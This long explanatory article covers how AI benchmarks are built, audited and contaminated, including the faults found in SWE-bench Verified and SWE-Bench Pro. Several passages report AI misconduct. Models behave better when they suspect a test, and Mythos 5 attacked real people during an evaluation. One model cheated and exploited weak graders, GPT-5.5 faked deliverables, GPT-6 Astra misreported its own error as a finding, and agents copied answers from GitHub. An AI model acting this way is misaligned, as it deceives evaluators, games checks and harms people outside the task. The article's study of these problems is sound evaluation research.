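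The task can also test skills that nobody meant to measure. A model that sets up 3 × 12 − 20 − 4 but then calculates 11 gets no point, even though its reasoning was correct. The creators gave their own model a calculator to avoid this, but other evaluators may not. Bean and colleagues would rather have the model submit the expression and let the scoring program calculate the answer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites research in which changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted models' scores. Those names don't affect the answers, so a score that depends on them partly reflects something other than reasoning.

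Exact match can reject right answers in the wrong format, and it can also accept right answers reached by wrong reasoning, because the harness checks only the final number. If the correct answer is 12, a model that copied the number from "trays of 12 rolls" without calculating anything would still be marked correct.

A broader claim about reasoning requires evidence from outside the test. GSM8K scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If they correlated just as strongly with scores on a vocabulary test, they would probably reflect something broader, such as model size. Predictive validity is how well scores predict later results, such as how many mistakes a model makes in a company's accounts. Ecological validity is how closely the test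 resembles real use. A word problem states every number the solver needs, whereas an accountant often has to find them.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. They want more clarity from people who treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

To find out how often test builders deal with these problems, the 29 reviewers working with Bean and colleagues answered 21 questions about each of the 445 papers. Among the results were:

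| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
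| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement was moderate, with an average Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. This statistic removes the agreement that random answers would produce. For a question with q options, it is

κ = (share of papers on which reviewers agree − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q).

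On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that reviewers agreed on about 76% of papers, so for roughly one paper in four the answer depended on who reviewed it. Some of these disagreements cancel out when the answers are combined into percentages. The table is therefore reliable enough to show that statistical tests were rare, but not that comparisons with people were more common than comparisons with realistic settings.

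Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the ability has several possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the papers (78.2% × 52.2%) therefore gave a widely accepted definition. Researchers can't be expected to settle what a contested term like "harmlessness" means before they test anything, and readers can at least disagree with a definition that a paper states. But leaderboards and launch announcements usually give the test's name and the score without the definition.

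Few benchmarks used complete real tasks, such as writing a working database query for a user's request. Many used invented tasks, like reading a fictional conversation and answering questions about what each person in it believes. Such a task can isolate one ability better than a real job can, but its creators need other evidence that the ability carries over to real conversations.

Test questions that are easy to obtain can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Pupils take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems poorly predicts how it will do with larger numbers.

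The 53.4% figure for evidence of validity is only partly reassuring, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier tests. But a paper can leave out the argument and still describe a good benchmark. GSM8K was published without an analysis of the errors models made, and it is still a sound test for school problems. The review therefore shows that readers often have little reason to trust a benchmark, but not how many benchmarks are bad.

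To address these gaps, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define the ability, measure it separately from other skills, choose representative items and explain the limits of any items they reuse. Creators should also prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the models' errors and explain why the test is valid. A checklist of these recommendations can be printed as an appendix, with an explanation for each one skipped. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to follow every recommendation.

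### Testing ability in general

Better definitions may not fix a benchmark that is supposed to cover everything. Raji, Bender and colleagues argued this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), named after a *Sesame Street* book about a museum that claims to contain everything. They objected to researchers treating ImageNet and GLUE as measures of progress towards general visual or language understanding. People chose the photographs and sentences in these benchmarks at a particular time and for particular reasons. Nobody can list everything that counts as understanding language, so a test builder can't draw a fair sample of it in the way they could pick random words from a dictionary for a spelling test. Raji and colleagues wanted narrower tests and more modest claims.

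Freiesleben and Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, are more willing to accept large claims, but they require people to state what each claim assumes. They argue that a score by itself measures only performance on one dataset under one scoring rule. One of their examples is a contest to predict how the lives of children from disadvantaged families would turn out. If every entrant predicts badly, the organisers can conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict only by assuming that the data contained the right information and that the entrants did not all miss a better method. A sociologist could accept every score and still dispute either assumption.

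Language models also make it harder to dismiss general ability altogether, because models that do well on one test often do well on others. A single flawed mathematics test might mislead people, but the separate errors of many tests should tend to average out. Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from this hope. Errors that the tests share, however, do not average out. If every test were multiple choice, whatever helps a model guess among the options would still raise its average.

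Psychologists analyze test scores with latent factor models, which assume that a few hidden abilities produce all the scores. If children aged five to fifteen were tested on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, the older children would do better at all three, and the dominant "ability" in the factor model would mostly be age. Size has a similar effect on language models, because larger models tend to score higher on nearly everything. Kearns found that the main "ability" in a standard factor model of their scores appeared to be a stand-in for size.

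Computer scientists had tried a different method, called observational scaling laws, which compresses a model's scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict how the model will do on a new task. But the method doesn't account for measurement error, so those numbers can reflect quirks of the available tests rather than abilities.

Kearns combined the two approaches. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard and included models' sizes and their scores on each task in BIG-Bench Hard. In the combined model, a language model's size affects its abilities, which produce its scores, with some error. Fitting this model to the data gives estimates of each language model's abilities and of how strongly each task depends on them. Evaluators can use these estimates to check convergent and discriminant validity. If two tasks labeled as tests of logic depend on different abilities, at least one is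 probably misnamed.

The combined model fitted the data better than the standard factor model when the comparison accounted for complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method. But it requires the size of each language model, which companies usually keep secret for their best ones. Someone still has to examine the tasks that share an ability and name it. The accurate predictions were also of other benchmark scores, which are not what an employer wants to know.

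### Scores and real work

Two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. In one version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Separate scores for each subject help show these differences, but they still come from benchmarks.

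Epoch AI has compared models on its own staff's work. In an October round, it gave six models 11 tasks each, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

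Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that this does not put them 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager given this report would have to find the mistake before using any of it, which could take longer than doing the experiment properly.

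In November Epoch tested six newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, had roughly equal scores there, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when people graded their work by hand. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which casts doubt on benchmarks that use language models as graders.

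A model can fail every task and still have a high average score, because missing a single requirement can cause it to fail a task. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. The choice of tasks also made failure on every task more likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but the remaining tasks then understate how much of the office's work models could take over.

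The 17-point gap is also less certain than a gap of that size on a large benchmark. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over a round of 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be a little more than two standard errors, so it would probably be real but could easily be half as large. The index had also been a fair guide in October, when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were three points apart on it and did equally well at the work.

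Other tests based on work can put the models in a different order. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks supplied by 14 specialised companies, in fields such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they call it bad at software engineering. They left out government and real estate because they expect the strongest models to matter less there. Their result and Epoch's can both be right, since a model may be better at financial analysis and worse at research reports. A test of "real work" also needs to define the term, which is about as broad as "reasoning".

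The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI systems can do work that a paying client would accept. It consists of 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each result with the freelancer's own work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. GPQA was already saturated by July 2026, while on the Remote Labor Index Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, 凤凰网 reports, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

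Part of the rise came from better scaffolds. In the new round, a second agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. It attempted 218 projects before American export controls interrupted the test, but counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score only to 14.6%.

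The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI graders that it had calibrated on older models. The graders put the models in roughly the right order, but they gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times its real score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could only detect by opening the file and inspecting the shape. A grader that can't use design software well enough to do the project will also struggle to check it. Tests of real work are expensive because they still need people with the right skills to judge the results.

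### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. This matters little for a mathematics exam, since the model still has to solve the problems. It matters much more for tests of whether a model cheats, deceives people or ignores its instructions, because a model could pass by behaving well only when it suspects a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem in which several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening. The model may have dismissed the idea in many of those cases, but a good result is still hard to interpret, since it may have behaved well only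 because it suspected a test.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of cases, misbehaves at rate a when it does, and misbehaves at rate b when it doesn't. The evaluators will measure

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose s is 96%, and a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves in a quarter of all other cases. Its measured rate of misbehavior will be only 1%. In ordinary use, where it might seldom suspect a test, the rate could be close to 25%. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a measured rate of 1% would not rule it out, and repeating the same test thousands of times would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

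Evaluators therefore need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of this. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during a behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But these percentages don't show whether the model's behaviour became better, worse or merely different.

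In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. That line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but hardly changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

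In the same work, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of similar traps and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, so Fable 5.2 seemed much more honest. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice concluded that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in how it handles recognisable traps. If so, a developer who tested honesty only with traps would conclude that Fable 5.2 is more honest when it is mainly better at recognising them.

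A model's statement that it is probably being tested is also weak evidence of what it would do outside a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

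They therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, because a model that would behave badly in ordinary use might also behave well then.

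## Faulty tests and the retirement of SWE-bench

A model can also get the wrong score because the answer key is wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found faults in more than 9% of those questions. The estimate for the whole test is 6.49%, which accounts for some subjects having many more questions than others.

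Some faults were copying errors. In college chemistry, part of a long question was sometimes listed as option A, which pushed the real option D off the list. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked, and in more than half of those, the answer key was wrong. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults, so the raw scores badly understated their ability.

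The effect is smaller across MMLU as a whole. A model that got every faulty question wrong and all the others right would score about 93.5%. The best models had passed 90% by the end of 2024, so faulty questions may have accounted for most of the points they were still missing.

Programming tests are harder to correct than a multiple-choice key, which experts can fix by changing a letter, because a bug can have many good fixes and the grader has to accept all of them. This requirement caused problems for SWE-bench, whose scores became a standard part of model launches.

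### How a bug becomes an item

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix bugs in real software. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced it in *SWE-bench* (2023) with 2,294 tasks drawn from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

Each item begins with an issue, a public message in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. For example, a user of Django, a toolkit for building websites, reported that it accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. A developer then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which altered the pattern that usernames must match. Pull requests usually include tests so the project's maintainers can confirm the change works.

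Each item starts with the project's code as it was just before the fix. The agent gets that code and the text of the issue, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that there are two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. For the Django bug, such a test could submit a username with a line break and check that it is rejected. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are there to catch edits that break something else. The agent gets the point only if its code passes both sets.

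This method takes little work because the project's developers have already written the tests. But they wrote them to check one particular fix, so an equally good fix from another programmer may fail. In one item, a user of the scikit-learn library points out that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test requires the code to display a warning in wording that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that made the setting work without adding that warning would fail the test.

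### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how far its models could work unsupervised, one of the risks it tracks before a release. In 2024 it worked with the benchmark's creators to remove the unfair items. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 items chosen at random. Three developers rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a good fix. An item was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3. The reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the items and vague descriptions in 38.3%. In all, 68.3% failed the review, and 500 of the remaining 540 or so became SWE-bench Verified.

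GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the original test. Some of the gain came from Verified having fewer items that would take a programmer over an hour. But scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had mostly removed items that nobody could pass. OpenAI also warned that models had probably trained on the projects' public code.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

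By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI suspected that the test was limiting scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, reports an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). The tests accepted only one way of writing the fix in 49 of these, and checked for things the description didn't mention in another 26.

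One of the 49 items involves pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code contained `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". A programmer could do this in several ways, and the original developer happened to put part of the fix in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests start by loading that function, but the description never mentions it. If an agent writes the same function and calls it `read_type_hint`, the tests crash before checking any diagrams, and the agent fails. All three reviewers had let this item through in 2024.

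The 82 faulty items are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the leading model, at 80.9%, could gain only 13 or 14 more items. The real number of faulty items is probably higher, because the audit skipped the 362 items that o3 usually solved.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) later checked all 500 items automatically. They gave two language models each item's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both models flagged 117 items, or 23%, as having tests that some reasonable fixes would fail. On items whose quality was already known, the pair caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. But nearly every leading system solves the fair items used in that trial, so the pair may make more mistakes on hard items.

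The 30 best public entries on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged items and 88% of the rest. To find out whether the tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them and then regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% passed. Counting all of those as correct would raise the leading entries' scores by up to 12 percentage points. But some were probably wrong, since loosening the tests on unflagged items also made 29% of the failed fixes pass.

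Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added stricter tests to Verified. About 20% of the fixes previously credited to the top 30 entries then failed, and all 30 entries changed rank. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in a total score, but they may still distort a ranking, because one system may lose more from overly strict tests while another gains more from weak ones.

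### Fixes that models knew from memory

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each item, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. All three recited some of the original fixes or details of the descriptions. Gemini produced details of the description and the new pattern when given only the ID of the Django username item.

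OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit shows that each model had been trained on some of the items, but not how many or how much this raised its score. The best evidence that it mattered is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might have remembered that too, so this is less clearly cheating than reciting a fix. A model without that information would still be at a disadvantage that has little to do with programming skill.

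OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Until something better was available, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### From Verified to Pro

Scale AI had released Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 items from 41 projects, 731 of them public. The public items come from projects whose licences should make companies wary of training on the code, and a private set uses code bought from start-ups. The average fix changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 items in Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

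To make the grading fair, Scale AI had people add a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public items with these additions and 8.4% without them. Such a large gap means that the tests depended heavily on details no programmer could have guessed. An item would still be unfair if the people writing the additions missed any of these details.

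The day after OpenAI recommended Pro, an outside auditor objected that it was much worse than Verified. The auditor had reviewed 100 random items with Claude's help and complained most about weak tests. One item calls for code that lets people join a forum by invitation without an email address, but its tests always supply one, so code that still required it would pass. Another item's tests date from when the project's own code was wrong, and an agent that followed the instructions correctly would fail them.

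Developers adopted Pro anyway. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to Pro, explaining in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that developers were shifting away from Verified.

More criticism followed in May 2026 from a start-up called Datacurve. It had a language model review the work of ten AI systems on 30 random Pro items. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's grader had rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. Both figures are probably shares of all attempts, since they add up to the third of all verdicts that Datacurve called wrong. The sample was small, and Datacurve was launching a competing test, DeepSWE. Its figures point mainly to overly strict tests, whereas the first auditor had complained most about weak ones.

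In June Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its index of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the fix from the project's stored history instead of working it out. The replacement, DeepSWE, has 113 newly written items with graders written by hand, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the Pro items in the index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The switch raised its total from 65 to 76 and moved it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSWE stayed in the index only until October, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

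### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of Pro's 731 public items. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI had these checked in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran each item's tests and read the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This check found 200 broken items (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each item, and they found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public items were broken and retracted its recommendation.

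Some faults were tiny. The Decoder describes an item whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other faults made an item too easy. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all items, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither group looked at the 445 items that the filter had passed, so the true total could be higher.

OpenAI also noted that the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), gives the first figure as GPT-5's score. Deng and colleagues list the same score for GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, with strict limits of 50 steps and $2 per item. At a high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in another table with no stated spending limit. Up to a third of the 57-point rise may therefore have come from more generous settings rather than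 better models.

### How scores can exceed the share of sound items

An 80.3% score is odd on a test with 30% broken items, since only 70% are sound. Scores on Verified had become just as odd by June, when R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. At most 83.6% of Verified's items were sound.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public items |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 731 |
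| Faulty items found by OpenAI | 82 | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Remaining items | 83.6% | 72.6% or 65.9% |
| Best score when OpenAI withdrew its support | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Best score in June 2026 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

A score of 95.5% on Verified is about 478 items. Even if Mythos 5 solved all 418 items without a known fault, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 faulty ones. The leading model's 80.3% on Pro is about 587 items, so it passed at least 56 broken items by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests, which accept incomplete work, can explain some of these passes. But the agents found only about 30 items with weak tests and the engineers about 69, so the model must have passed at least 26 items by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', despite strict tests or a bad description.

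We can only infer why it passed them. It may have guessed what the tests required, since some faulty items can still be solved. Aggarwal and Hu found four items whose tests required a detail such as the exact wording of an error message, yet at least 90% of the leading entries had passed them. Agents that follow a project's usual style will often make the same choices as its developers. Memorization is another possible explanation, and OpenAI's examples make it likely for Verified. For Pro, OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

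A third explanation is that agents looked up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of Pro, reports that one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those items. The other 114 equal 15.6% of the public test, which is more than the gap between the 80.3% score and the 72.6% of items that the agents considered sound. The paper doesn't name the model, and published scores came from different set-ups, so nobody can simply subtract 15.6 points from the record.

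### The repaired test

Scale AI and Reflection AI released Pro V2 in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public items and discarded 89. Their summary that two-thirds of the items needed attention makes the old test look worse than it was, since many of the repairs only adjusted how the grading software ran. Excluding faults in the grading set-up and miscellaneous edits, 212 items (29%) had faulty descriptions or tests, almost the same share as OpenAI estimated.

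If a test checked something that the description left out, the repairers added it to the description rather than rewriting the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor the fix, then wrote code from the new description, and the repair counted only if that code passed. One item calls for a scan of the applications on a Mac. Its test required the name "Sample", but the description led agents to report "Sample.app". After the repairers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, five systems solved the item, which none had solved before.

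On the 642 remaining items, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. The other ten systems scored between 87.2% and 99.1%. Fairer grading explains part of the rise, but the new descriptions also give agents more detail about what to write, and blocking the network doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix it has memorized. V2 is a sound test and still useful for comparing cheaper models, but when it came out, a year after Pro's launch, the top scores were already too high to rank the best models. Pro's makers also selected 51 hard items, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't separate the top four systems.

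### Who checks a standard test

OpenAI helped to create Verified, audited it and persuaded others to abandon it, then recommended Pro and later withdrew that recommendation. Its own models were in the rankings throughout. When it withdrew its support for Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the test, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that users accused OpenAI of changing the exam because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken it.

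The audit is sound, though its timing may well have been convenient. Scale AI had an incentive to defend its own benchmark, yet it repaired or removed about as many badly written items as OpenAI had called broken. OpenAI's earlier recommendation of Pro is harder to excuse. OpenAI had just learned from Verified how often tests taken from pull requests reject good work, and Pro's tests came from the same kind of source. It checked Pro for contamination before recommending it, but didn't publish a check of the items until more than four months later.

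Review before release did not catch all the faults in either benchmark, even though three developers had approved every item in Verified and people had reviewed every test in Pro. A reviewer who reads a description next to its official fix can easily miss that the tests would reject a different valid fix. Dan and colleagues found 39 suspect items only by running strong agents and studying the solutions that the tests had rejected. Such faults come to light as models improve, so somebody has to keep checking a benchmark for as long as people use it.

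*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), an essay accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests and their checks for leaked answers. They would also report a second score for each system on any cleaner subset. On Verified, a second score without the 82 faulty items would have shown how much of a model's lead depended on those items.

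The rule would not specify who does the auditing. OpenAI, Datacurve and Scale AI did most of it because they had the money and the motive, and each had a commercial stake in what it found. But audits need not be prohibitively expensive. Scale AI's 23 engineers spent 404 hours on their review, about ten weeks' work for one person. Aggarwal and Hu's method, developed at Purdue University, needs only two requests to a language model per item, or 1,462 for all of Pro's public items, so a university group with no product to sell could run it on every new version of a test. It would still miss some faulty items, since on Pro it caught 78% of those that people had already found to be too strict. It also relies on two models from Anthropic and OpenAI to do the checking.

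## Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. One example is the SWE-bench fixes that models recited from memory. Auditing the answer key for errors doesn't detect contamination. A model might have answered the questions correctly without having seen them, so evidence of contamination doesn't by itself show that a score is too high, or by how much.

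### How the questions get in

Benchmark builders usually post their questions and answers on a public website, and developers gather training text from the web in bulk. A developer who blocks the original page may still pick up copies, because new benchmarks soon appear in other people's repositories, forum threads and datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) noticed in *Time Travel in LLMs* that Hugging Face hosted copies of two datasets even though the datasets' licences prohibited it.

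A model can also learn the answer to a test question without seeing the official test file. Teachers put test questions in course materials and bloggers explain the solutions, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out. Developers also train models on large collections of sample requests and answers, which may include unnoticed test questions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Nectar, which combines prompts from at least six sources with answers from several language models. Anyone who trains on Nectar would struggle to trace the origins of all its data.

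Testing a model that runs on a company's servers can also expose the questions, because evaluators have to send them to the company and can't check what it does with them. Many companies let customers turn off the storage of prompts, but policies can change and employees can make mistakes. Evaluators normally keep the answer key to themselves, but this only partly protects the test, since a company that stored the questions could pay experts to answer them.

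### Searching the training text

Before using a test, developers can search their training data for text that matches it. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words shared with a test item when it trained GPT-3, and for shared runs of 50 characters with GPT-4. For most leading models, only the developer has the data to do this. Such searches can also raise false alarms, because a reading test that uses Wikipedia passages will match Wikipedia even if its questions never leaked.

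The search misses questions that have been reworded. The problem about the baker's rolls could reappear with a florist who ties three bunches of 12 roses, sells 20 of the roses and gives away 4. The answer is still 12, but no long run of words matches. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that translations also get past this kind of matching.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such near-copies are in the data used to train Olmo 3, one of the few recent models whose training data is public. They searched 1% of the general text and all the data from later stages of training. A program selected the passages closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. They found at least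 one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

Some of these matches are hard to call leaks. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its match is ordinary code that does that. Most programmers have written something similar. A model that learned from this code has learned a bit of programming, but its MBPP score is then weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

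The team also measured the effect on scores by training three small models on data that included reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test made up of long puzzles such as murder mysteries. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. The team included four rewordings of each item per 10,000 training examples, to match the rate it had found for MBPP. But it did this for 125 puzzles at once, so rewordings of a single test made up 5% of all the examples, which is a high share. In a separate experiment, training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised Olmo 3's score on a different set of Python problems from 55% to 67%.

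### Looking for traces in the model

Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they look for signs of it in the model's answers. Golchin and Surdeanu told a model the name of a dataset, gave it the first part of an item and asked for the rest. One item starts with a dog chasing a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly supplied the second half, "The cat waited at the top." When the prompt didn't name the dataset, GPT-4 wrote a different sentence. The researchers tried ten items from each dataset and counted the dataset as contaminated if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test items from three of the seven datasets.

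This method needs only ordinary access to the model, but an exact match can be a lucky guess. Items in that dataset typically replace a pronoun with a noun, so a model that knew only the format could have written the sentence about the cat. The method agreed with human experts in 92–100% of cases, but the experts didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data either. In a stronger test, the researchers deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on three datasets, and the method detected all three. The method can still miss contamination if a model has learned from a question but can't recite it, or if the developer has trained the model not to reproduce copyrighted text.

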